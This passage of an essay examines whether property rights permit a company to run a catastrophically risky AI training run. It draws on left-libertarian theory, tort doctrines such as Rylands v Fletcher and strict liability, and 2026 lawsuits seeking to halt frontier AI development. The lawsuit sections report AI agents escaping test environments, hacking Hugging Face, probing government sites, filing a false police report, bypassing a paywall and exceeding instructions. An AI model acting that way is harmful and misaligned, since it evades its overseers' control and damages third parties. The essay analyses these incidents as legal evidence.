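Old books are a harder case, because their authors are dead and the copyrights have expired. Vallentyne says that almost all libertarians would treat abandoned artefacts like natural resources. If a Victorian novel counts as abandoned, everyone might have a claim to it, although the proviso would still require little of a company that only copied it. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) instead argues for a right of access, on the grounds that copyrights expire and public libraries lend books to rich and poor alike. It concludes that AI trained on public knowledge shouldn't be available only to people who can afford it. However, a right to use the finished model would not help anyone killed by the training run.

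*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) claims that training materials account for most of a model's value and that the work inside AI companies is "incidental". It points out that the companies all reuse the same basic public data, such as Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. This shows that the companies need the data, but not that the data accounts for most of a model's value. If two companies train on the same web pages and one model turns out much better, the difference must come from something else, such as engineers, computing power or private data.

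### A share of the money and a right to refuse

Most left-libertarian theories give the public a claim to a share of the proceeds from natural resources, but not a claim to forbid their use. Vallentyne says that a property rule doesn't protect unowned natural resources, so people may use them without asking, but they must pay if they take too much. A version that caps ownership could limit how much copper an AI company may own, but it would block a harmless computing cluster that was too big and allow a dangerous run on a small one.

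Joint ownership does include a right to refuse, but that right does not depend on risk. Any owner could veto the use of shared resources for a weather forecast as easily as for the example run. A milder form of joint ownership lets a majority decide how the resources are used, but not whether other people's lives may be put at risk. If 5 billion people voted to let the company use the minerals, the vote would not give it permission to endanger the other 3 billion, who would still own their bodies.

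The company's payment for natural resources doesn't also settle what it owes people for the risk. A company that used an identical cluster only to forecast the weather would owe the same amount, so no part of the payment is for the danger. The payment would also be far too small. Suppose, for illustration, that the raw materials and energy behind the cluster were worth $8 billion in their natural state. An equal share would be $1 a person, but at $10 million a death, each person would bear an expected harm of $100,000.

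In the neighbours variant, the global fund would pay the five people under threat of death no more than it paid anyone on the other side of the world. Under Otsuka's version, some of them might get less than a stranger with a disability. That may be a fair way to divide the value of copper, but it can't also serve as payment for risking the neighbours' lives.

The proviso that nobody may ruin more than a fair share of the earth doesn't cover the danger, though the company might argue that it does because the company would have to pay for any breach. Vallentyne does apply the proviso to people who destroy natural resources without claiming to own them. But people fear the run could kill them, and a payment for ruined minerals wouldn't cover that.

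A right to refuse would have to come from the other half of left-libertarianism, self-ownership. Vallentyne and colleagues point out that someone who fully owns a hammer may use it only if they have permission to use whatever it strikes, such as another person's car. Premise 2 of the property argument therefore goes beyond even full ownership. Vallentyne also says it is unjust to kill innocent people against their will, however much this promotes equality or other good ends, so a large contribution to an equality fund couldn't buy the right to kill them.

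Left-libertarians are less clear about risk. On what Vallentyne and colleagues call the strict view, an act can violate someone's self-ownership even if it has only a tiny chance of touching them. A person fighting a dangerous fire would violate the rights of a bystander a hundred yards away if a chip of stone lightly flicked the bystander's hand. Most libertarians find this absurd, so the three authors prefer a looser view, which leaves the answer open if at least one of these conditions holds:

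1. The chance of contact is very small.
2. The harm would be trivial.
3. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.
4. The act brings other people enormous benefits, such as avoiding a catastrophe.

The 1 in 1,000,000 variant meets the first condition. The original run clearly fails the second and third, but the company could argue that a 1 in 100 chance is very small, or that its model would prevent pandemics. If both arguments fail, the looser view forbids the run, just as the strict view does. But the three authors don't say what chance counts as very small, so left-libertarians who hold the looser view still have to answer Nozick's question of how much risk is too much.

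Even if the run violates people's rights, it doesn't follow that they may stop it in advance. Vallentyne lists "prior restraint" among an owner's powers of enforcement, but he thinks the idea of full ownership doesn't settle how strong those powers are. He has proposed limiting force to whatever minimises uncompensated harm. That seems to favour stopping the example run, because nobody could compensate its victims.

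*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* weakens the company's position in another way. It argues that the proviso is so demanding that almost no one has ever satisfied it, so people own their bodies but hardly anything else. If so, the company has no natural property right in its cluster, and switching off the power would not violate one. But by the same argument, hospitals and farmers would have no natural right to their property either, which is a serious drawback to defeating premise 1 this way.

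### Public shares in AI companies

Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, is the most ambitious recent attempt to give the public a share. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies, paid in shares that an independent commission would manage for the public. Americans could receive annual payments from the fund, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. The idea was popular in one survey, reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026).

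Sanders focuses on text, describing AI as built on the work of millions of people, including their tweets and emails (Fortune, 2026). He compares his fund with those of Norway and Alaska, on the principle that the public should share in wealth from "a public resource" (reproduced in Capitol Releases). In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind those funds. The objection has force on left-libertarian grounds because both funds grew out of oil, which nobody made, while living people wrote much of the text used to build AI and may have individual claims to it.

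The plan's rationale also supports a wider group of owners than the plan includes. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, writes that because AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, its wealth "must benefit humanity". But the payments would go to Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. A volunteer in India who wrote hundreds of encyclopedia articles would get nothing, even though an American who never wrote anything online would get a full payment. Steiner's fund would be global, and Vallentyne sees no reason to confine the value of natural resources to the country where they lie.

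Sanders's plan would give the government some control over AI companies, which a simple dividend would not. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reports that the government would get voting seats and equal representation on each company's board, with power to block decisions it considers harmful to citizens. The government might then be able to stop the example run. But the argument from collective knowledge doesn't explain why it should have that power, since the run would be just as dangerous if the company had written all the training data itself. A regulator could have the same power without owning shares, and it would lose no profits by using it, whereas the fund would give up half the gains from any run it stopped.

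Other proposals rely on gifts or bargains. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that President Trump spoke warmly of making the public partners in AI. A donation doesn't require anyone to prove that the public already had a claim to the shares, but it raises the question of what the donor wants in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. If a company gave the public shares in exchange for permission to take risks, the deal would confuse the public's claim to a share of AI's wealth with people's claim not to be put at risk, and governments would be selling permission that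 belongs to the people at risk.

Payment for data comes closer to what authors could claim for their labour. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), a research agenda, draws on work about content licensing deals and systems that require consent before a company may use someone's data. It also cites the startup Mercor, which connects AI companies with experts who help train models. Such arrangements let individuals set terms for their own work. However, a novelist who refuses can't stop the training run, because the company can remove her novel and carry on.

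### A share of the universe for every living person

In an online discussion of libertarianism and AI, one participant worried that AI systems might gradually outcompete people for every job and then outbid them for land and energy, without ever stealing anything. Another proposed extending equal shares to the whole universe by assigning every living person a random sliver of it now, which they could keep or trade. If AI systems respected these property rights, people would still own something valuable after their labour had become worthless.

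The first participant replied that people wouldn't keep their shares for long. Someone short of money might sell a galaxy for next month's rent, and a very persuasive AI could talk others out of theirs. The proposer answered that people who cared about the distant future could buy from those who didn't, and that the law could treat extreme persuasion as a kind of theft. The first participant's objection is close to Cohen's worry that free trade would soon undo an equal start, except that here the other traders might be much cleverer than any human.

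The proposer admitted that including only people alive now was arbitrary. A child born the day after the allotment would own nothing unless someone gave her a share. Vallentyne's continuing proviso would require existing owners to leave a share for her, and Otsuka's lifetime leases would return each share to common ownership when its holder died. Either rule would also make it harder for an AI company to buy the universe permanently from the first generation.

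The scheme addresses a future in which people survive but lose their wealth, so it offers little protection against the example run. It might even make the run more tempting, because someone who owned a distant galaxy might accept a 1 in 100 chance of death in the hope that a powerful model would find a way to reach it and make them rich. They would be entitled to take that risk with their own life, but the run would impose the same risk on other galaxy owners, who might prefer to stay alive even if they never reached theirs.

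## Rylands v Fletcher and the law of dangerous things kept on one's own land

Philosophers have not agreed on how much danger an owner may create for other people, but judges have had to decide the question in lawsuits between neighbours.

In *Aldred's Case* (1610), William Aldred complained that a neighbour had built a pigsty beside his house. The defence argued that nobody should have a nose so delicate that he can't bear the smell of pigs. Aldred won, and the judge Edward Coke cited the maxim *sic utere tuo* (use your own so as not to injure another's) in his report of the case.

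The maxim is a weaker objection than it seems to premise 2 of the property argument, that owners may use what they own as they choose, because it doesn't identify which harms are forbidden. Coke's report also says that Aldred could not have sued over the loss of a pleasant view, although that too would have made his house worse to live in, and the maxim doesn't explain why the law treats smells differently. In 1858 an English judge, William Erle, called it "mere verbiage". The law allows owners to damage a neighbour's property in some ways but not others, so a judge can apply the maxim only after working out what the law forbids, when it is no longer needed. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later wrote that it teaches "nothing but a benevolent yearning". Honoré's prohibition of harmful use has the same weakness.

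Judges worked out what the maxim meant case by case, through the law of private nuisance, which forbids only interference that is substantial and unreasonable for the neighbourhood. In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a London confectioner had used noisy mortars for more than twenty years when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the confectioner's wall. The court ordered the confectioner to stop, whereas Rothbard would have said that the confectioner had homesteaded the right to make that much noise. A silent danger that will probably never hurt anyone is much harder to treat as a nuisance than noise is, and English judges had to say more about such dangers after a reservoir burst in Lancashire.

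### The reservoir and the mine

In 1860 John Rylands wanted water for his mill and hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. They came across old mine shafts loosely filled with soil and didn't seal them properly. Nobody realised that passages led from the shafts towards Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Soon after the reservoir was first filled, the water broke through and flooded the mine, causing £937 of damage.

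Fletcher's claim fitted none of the usual categories. The flood was too indirect to be a trespass, it was a single event rather than a continuing nuisance, and Rylands himself hadn't been careless. The first court found for Rylands by two votes to one. In 1866 a higher court unanimously reversed that decision, and Mr Justice Blackburn stated a new rule, which Lord Cairns later quoted in the House of Lords (*Rylands v Fletcher*, 1868). Anyone who for his own purposes brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk. If it escapes, he must pay for the natural consequences, unless the escape was the victim's own fault or perhaps an act of God. Blackburn applied the rule equally to straying cattle, sewage and the fumes from a chemical works.

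Lord Cairns agreed but limited the rule to a "non-natural use" of land. A mine owner may dig out all his coal even if groundwater then seeps into the mine below, but he must pay for the damage if he pumps water into it. Lord Cranworth added that a person who accumulates a dangerous thing is responsible "however careful he may have been". According to Casemine, a legal database, Cranworth relied on the same maxim as Coke.

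This is strict liability, and it goes further than Rothbard's version because the mill owners had to pay for damage that their contractors' carelessness had caused. An AI company that hired another firm to run its training could not avoid liability under Blackburn's rule by blaming that firm.

But the rule leaves owners free to keep dangerous things on their land, as Rylands was free to build his reservoir, and makes them pay for the damage if those things escape. A defender of the property argument could therefore accept the rule and still insist on starting the example training run.

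The judges had reason to take the danger of reservoirs seriously. Dams had burst in Yorkshire in 1852 and 1864, killing more than 300 people. Lord Bingham recalled in a 2003 judgment, reproduced by judy.legal, that Cairns had advised on compensation after the 1864 disaster, while still a barrister.

### How later judges narrowed the rule

In *Read v Lyons* (1946), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured Norah Read, a government inspector working there. The House of Lords held that she could not recover under Blackburn's rule because nothing had escaped from the factory. An engineer hurt inside a data centre would have the same difficulty. Someone harmed outside it might argue that a model which copied itself onto other computers had escaped, but a court would first have to decide whether software is a "thing" that a company keeps on its land.

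*Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993) added that defendants are liable only if they could have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred. A tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent for years, and the solvent travelled underground to a borehole more than a mile away, making the water unfit to sell. The tannery did not have to pay because nobody could have foreseen this contamination at the time of the spills. AI companies would find this defence harder to use for the worst outcomes, since their own leaders have publicly warned of human extinction.

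The most important modern case is *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). A council's water pipe leaked, an embankment collapsed, and a gas company spent about £94,000 protecting its exposed gas main. The House of Lords held that piping water to a block of flats was an ordinary use of land and that the council owed nothing. Lord Bingham wanted the rule to apply only to uses that are "extraordinary and unusual" for their time and place. Under his test, as Litigation Letter summarises it, the defendant must have done something he should have recognised as exceptionally dangerous if there were an escape, "however unlikely an escape might have been thought to be".

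This test judges danger by how much harm an escape would cause, whereas Nozick's formula multiplied the harm by its probability. The 1 in 1,000,000 variant therefore counts as exceptionally dangerous, just as the original run does, since both could kill everyone. The test would be far too strict for deciding what people may do, but it is more reasonable for deciding who should pay, because the owner of a very safe reservoir will hardly ever have to.

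The company could reply that its run is an ordinary use of land. An older definition, quoted in teaching material from Oxford University Press, excludes from the rule uses that are proper for the general benefit of the community, and the company expects its model to benefit everyone. But in *Cambridge Water*, Lord Goff refused to treat a tannery's storage of chemicals as ordinary merely because it provided local jobs. *Rylands does not apply to Statutory Works* reports that Lord Hoffmann proposed a different guide in *Transco*, which is whether the victim could have insured against the damage, as a gas company can insure its pipes. Nobody can insure against the end of the world, so this guide would not help the company.

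A much larger gap is that the rule does not cover personal injury. According to a summary on the legal database i-law, it protects interests in land, so victims cannot recover damages for injuries to themselves. In the neighbours variant, the heirs could use the rule to claim for a ruined house but not for the death of the person who lived in it. To claim for the death, they would ordinarily have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

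In the Australian case *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), a contractor's welding started a fire that did A$2.5 million of damage to a neighbouring business. The High Court absorbed Blackburn's rule into negligence by five votes to two. But it held that someone who brings a dangerous substance or activity onto his land must ensure that everyone involved takes care, and takes more care the greater the danger. This would probably serve the heirs better than the English rule, because negligence covers deaths and a jury would quickly decide that a reasonable company doesn't start a run with a 1 in 100 chance of killing its neighbours.

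### Abnormally dangerous activities in the United States

American courts have mostly shifted the focus of the rule from dangerous things kept on land to dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives as examples a dynamite blast that throws rubble at a passer-by and a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand. The victims can claim compensation for bodily injury even if the blaster and the tiger's owner took reasonable precautions.

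Many courts follow six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American case law. Suppose that the 1 in 100 chance in the example run is what remains after the company has taken every reasonable precaution:

1. The degree of risk. A 1 in 100 chance of death is very high for a business to impose on other people.
2. The likely size of the harm. No harm could be larger.
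3. Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. By assumption, it can't.
4. Whether the activity is common. Many people drive, but only a few companies train frontier models.
5. Whether the place is suitable. Blasting in a desert endangers fewer people than blasting in a city, but no place on Earth would make the run safer.
6. Whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its danger. At $10 million a death, the expected harm is $800 trillion, so the company would have to show enormous benefits.

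A court weighs these factors together and doesn't require all six. The example run is a very clear case. The neighbours variant is also strong, especially if the company could have moved its cluster somewhere uninhabited. The 1 in 1,000,000 variant is less certain, because the first factor favours the company.

Keith Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts should apply this doctrine to advanced AI as it is today. Porcaro's main evidence is that an OpenAI model under test breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its model was responsible. Under negligence law, a jury would have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where researchers are still finding out, a question that strict liability avoids. Porcaro would also let victims collect from either the hosting provider or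 the user of the model, which would help where a developer rents its chips.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for physical harm, and the Hugging Face breach mainly exposed data. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises another difficulty, which is that the harm AI can do is unpredictable, whereas dynamite, though very dangerous, does harm within predictable limits. This unpredictability is a reason for strict liability, because care is less reliable when nobody knows what to guard against. But American courts also require a victim to prove that the injury was of the kind that made the activity dangerous, and unpredictability makes that harder.

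### Orders to stop and orders to pay

So far the owner has only had to pay. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the alternatives in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the article behind the distinction that Nozick's readers use. In a dispute between a factory and the people who breathe its smoke, they found that a court has four choices:

1. The neighbours may stop the smoke, so the factory must buy their permission.
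2. The factory may go on, but must pay damages set by the court.
3. The factory may go on without paying, so the neighbours must pay it to stop.
4. The neighbours may stop the smoke, but must pay the factory's losses.

The property argument requires the third result, in which nobody may stop the company. Blackburn's rule gives the second. The fourth has a precedent from 1972, when an Arizona court ordered a cattle feedlot to move away from a new retirement town and made the town's developer pay for the move.

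*Boomer v Atlantic Cement* (1970) shows how a court can turn a right to stop a nuisance into a right to payment. Dirt and vibration from a cement plant near Albany, New York, harmed the houses around it. Earlier New York decisions would have entitled the owners to an order closing the plant. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the permanent damage to the owners' property was about $185,000. The court granted an order against the plant that would lapse once the company paid the owners that sum. Judge Jasen objected in dissent that the majority was licensing a continuing wrong.

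The same comparison would not help the company in the example run, since no cluster is worth close to $800 trillion. In the neighbours variant, the result is disturbing. Five neighbours each face an expected harm of $100,000, so a court that only compared costs might let a company with a $10 billion cluster endanger their lives if it paid them $500,000 in total. The court in Boomer set a price on dirtying the neighbours' houses, but it doesn't follow that a court may set a price on a chance of killing someone who refuses to sell.

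Calabresi and Melamed usually prefer damages when bargaining with many people would cost too much, as it would with 8 billion. But damages can replace bargaining only if a court can assess them and the defendant can pay. A separate question is whether a court would order a company to stop before any harm has occurred. Plaintiffs put that question to a California court in November 2026.

### Losses too large to pay

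The economist Steven Shavell gave the name "judgment proof" to people who can't pay for all the harm they might do. Let p be the chance of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, and A everything the company owns. A company that could always pay would expect damages of p × L. A real company expects only

p × (the smaller of L and A).

Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans a training run with a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 trillion and the expected loss $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected bill is only $5 billion. A $20 billion precaution that halved the risk would spare other people $50 billion in expected losses but save the company only $2.5 billion, so a company that cared only about its own money would not buy it.

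The company can weaken the threat of liability further by carrying out the run through a subsidiary that owns very little. The threat works better in the neighbours variant, because the company has more than enough money to pay $50 million for five deaths. Liability after the event therefore deters a company adequately when it might kill a few people, far less when it might kill a million, and not at all when it might kill everyone.

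Compulsory insurance helps with the middle of that range. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on nuclear power. AI developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for certain serious accidents, so that victims always know whom to sue, but their liability would be capped so that insurers will cover it. The paper argues that very high liability would reduce the amount of AI work companies do without making them more careful. That would be a drawback for most technologies, but doing less is the only precaution available for the example run. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that commercial insurers cannot cover existential risks, and suggests that government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on risk. This would resemble apocalypse insurance, with the money going to the state.

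### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to smaller accidents that came close to something worse. Hanson's foom liability is similar, but it multiplies damages for each warning sign, while Weil ties the amount to the size of the uncompensable risk.

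In simplified form, if p × L is the expected loss from the catastrophe and n is the chance of a related near miss, the court would have to add

(p × L) ÷ n

to the damages for the near miss. Take the 1 in 1,000,000 variant, whose expected loss is $80 billion at $10 million a death. Suppose such a run also has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking into a hospital's computers and doing $50 million of damage, for the same underlying reason. To make the company bear the whole risk, the court would have to award $800 billion on top of the $50 million.

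Few companies could pay that, so the earlier problem comes up again. For the original run, the figure would be $8,000 trillion, or about eighty years of the world's economic output. If the chance of extinction were 1 in a billion, it would be $800 million, which a large company could pay. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that scales with their models' dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). An insurer could then in effect veto the example run by refusing to cover it, but the insurance requirement would be the main thing stopping the run.

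American law would also need to change. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice or something close to it, and in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. The award in the hospital case would be 16,000 times the loss.

Readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's own summary of the proposal, objected that companies might prevent the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. A company could, for example, keep its test machines off the internet, which would prevent embarrassing break-ins but wouldn't reduce the model's tendency to attempt them. Weil agrees that this is a real problem and would make the punitive damages depend on how far the steps that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. That is the right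 thing to measure, but a court would have to estimate it without any past catastrophes as evidence.

Some catastrophes may also come without any near miss, and Weil concedes in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with these. He adds that it can't deal with races between laboratories either. If one laboratory's breakthrough leads its rivals to hurry and take less care, no court could sensibly hold the first laboratory liable for what the rivals do.

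These concessions bear on a dispute about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, by making developers bear the costs of risks they impose on others. Weil has a point about real training runs, because officials may not know whether a run is dangerous, and a company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows. Those who would rely on liability less are right about the example run, where everyone knows the odds and the company will never have to pay. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines the two approaches. It would class the training of highly capable, general and autonomous AI as abnormally dangerous, exempt systems that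 developers can show to be safe, and have legislation say when courts may halt high-risk development.

### Courts and bills in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 Porcaro still expected that somebody would eventually ask a court to treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. The best-known European AI ruling of that summer concerned responsibility for false statements rather than dangerous things. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they express the company's own business activity. The European Commission had already withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability.

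The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does harm, or on how careful a developer has to be. Several members of Congress want to settle these questions by statute. Around the beginning of October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths connected with AI cyberattacks (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act", which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers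 (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The AI LEAD Act of 2025 includes strict liability for defective AI products, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the Act draws partly on a model bill from ALEC, which also offers the *Right to Compute Act*. Strict liability is reasonably compatible with a right to compute, since an owner can be free to compute and still have to pay for the damage. But the Act's strict liability covers unreasonably dangerous defects present when a company deploys its system, and the example run could kill everyone before the company had deployed anything.

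## The 2026 lawsuits asking courts to stop frontier AI development

Some opponents of frontier AI have started asking judges to act before a disaster happens, because a disaster could leave nobody to sue. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. They want the power to stop owners from building a dangerous model with their own computers, which nobody may have under the property argument.

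### What the nonprofits want a judge to forbid

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under this law, but a judge may order a business to stop a practice or not to begin one it has proposed. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports for the Associated Press that the nonprofits want the companies to stop developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

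1. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
2. Developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The last three are about deployment, so they wouldn't clearly cover the example training run. Only the first two concern development itself, and they are harder to fit under the statute. A plaintiff usually shows that a practice is unlawful by pointing to another law it breaks. Hacking is a crime, but the companies can reply that nobody told their models to hack. It is hard to find a statute that forbids building a very capable model, so this part of the suit depends heavily on the law of public nuisance.

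The plaintiffs must also show that they themselves lost money or property. As Swenson notes, they say the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), provided the organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and wasn't just preparing to sue.

Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled.

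### The incidents and the warnings

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environments in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked an outside platform. "Hundreds" is the plaintiffs' figure, but nobody seriously disputes that the Hugging Face breach, which Porcaro also cites, took place. In another Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) writes that OpenAI halted development for a time after the breach became public.

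Some of the other incidents sound worse in the complaint than in the news. The plaintiffs describe unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, which *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) calls a Medicare statistics portal. They also cite press reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report and that another got past a paywall to Georgia's vote counts.

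The evidence about US government websites is also mixed. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. But OpenAI disclosed that agents had found keys to the department's data, though they gathered only public information. Agents also collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions.

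Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The incidents are therefore good evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their models, but much weaker evidence that a model will kill people.

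As evidence of the danger, the plaintiffs cite statements from the companies and their leaders. They quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's remark about "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The Associated Press separately reports the statements by Amodei and Musk.

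A court can normally use a party's own statements against it, but such statements don't establish the risk of any particular training run. Amodei's 25% estimate covers the whole industry and everything that might go very badly, including outcomes that people would survive. The example stipulates the risk of its training run, but plaintiffs in a real case would have to turn a general warning into a figure, or at least a range, for the risk of what the defendant is about to do.

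The newest evidence comes from the document that Anthropic must file, describing its risks to investors, in order to sell shares to the public. According to Platkin LLP, Anthropic stated in an amended filing of 10 November that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that all insurers together might be unable to cover it. Companies tend to list every conceivable disaster in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence that there might not be enough insurance to pay for one, which matters because judges often refuse to forbid an act if money could compensate for it afterwards.

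### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) is mainly about ChatGPT's users. The state alleges that the chatbot has encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and collected children's data without their parents' consent, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. It also cites the defendants' statements about human extinction to argue that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. The state's claims include public nuisance, and it seeks damages, civil penalties and orders against the alleged violations, but does not expressly ask for a ban on new models.

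WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the case to federal court and that Florida asked the judge in July to send it back. By 28 September the state was again filing in the Highlands County circuit court, where it requested a temporary injunction, an order that lasts during a case, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for a slowdown. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," they wrote, in a passage that Stan quotes. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal.

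OpenAI had already announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its latest models, so the pause was not a response to Florida's request. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Three days later it delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

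Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

### When a danger becomes a public nuisance

Public nuisance law, unlike private nuisance law, protects rights that everyone shares, such as travelling on a road or breathing clean air. In California, a nuisance includes anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, and courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. The nonprofits allege that the companies create a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with the use of other people's computers.

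The example run threatens the entire public, but it doesn't make anyone ill or damage anything unless something goes wrong. Judges faced a similar problem with gunpowder. In *People v Sands* (1806), a New York court refused to treat fifty barrels stored near houses in Brooklyn as a nuisance, because the prosecutors hadn't alleged careless storage. In *Myers v Malcolm* (1844), another New York court held that keeping a large quantity insecurely in a wooden building near other people's homes was a public nuisance. On this approach, whether a danger counts as a nuisance may depend on how well the owner guards it. The parties would therefore dispute whether an AI company is careful enough, with the company citing its safety team and the plaintiffs citing Hugging Face.

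More recently, judges have disagreed about whether public nuisance covers products. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers in 2021, partly because it thought regulating products was the legislature's job. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint manufacturers responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes even though they knew it was dangerous. The California ruling helps the nonprofits, but lead paint had been poisoning children for decades by the time that case came to trial, and most of what the nonprofits fear hasn't happened.

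### Orders against harm that has not happened yet

Courts have long been willing to stop some harms in advance, though they usually require strong proof. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), an English paper manufacturer wanted to stop a neighbour from heaping chemical waste beside a river upstream. The judge refused the order because he required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage. He thought the neighbour might take enough care to keep liquid draining from the waste out of the river, and that someone might discover how to make the liquid harmless before it began to flow. AI companies could make much the same argument about research into safer models.

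An American case is more helpful to the plaintiffs. In *Village of Wilsonville v SCA Services* (1981), the state's environmental agency had permitted a chemical-waste site above an abandoned mine in Illinois. Experts testified that the ground could sink and the chemicals could leak or explode. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered the operator to close the site and remove the waste without waiting for a disaster. One of the judges, Howard Ryan, added that a court should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe.

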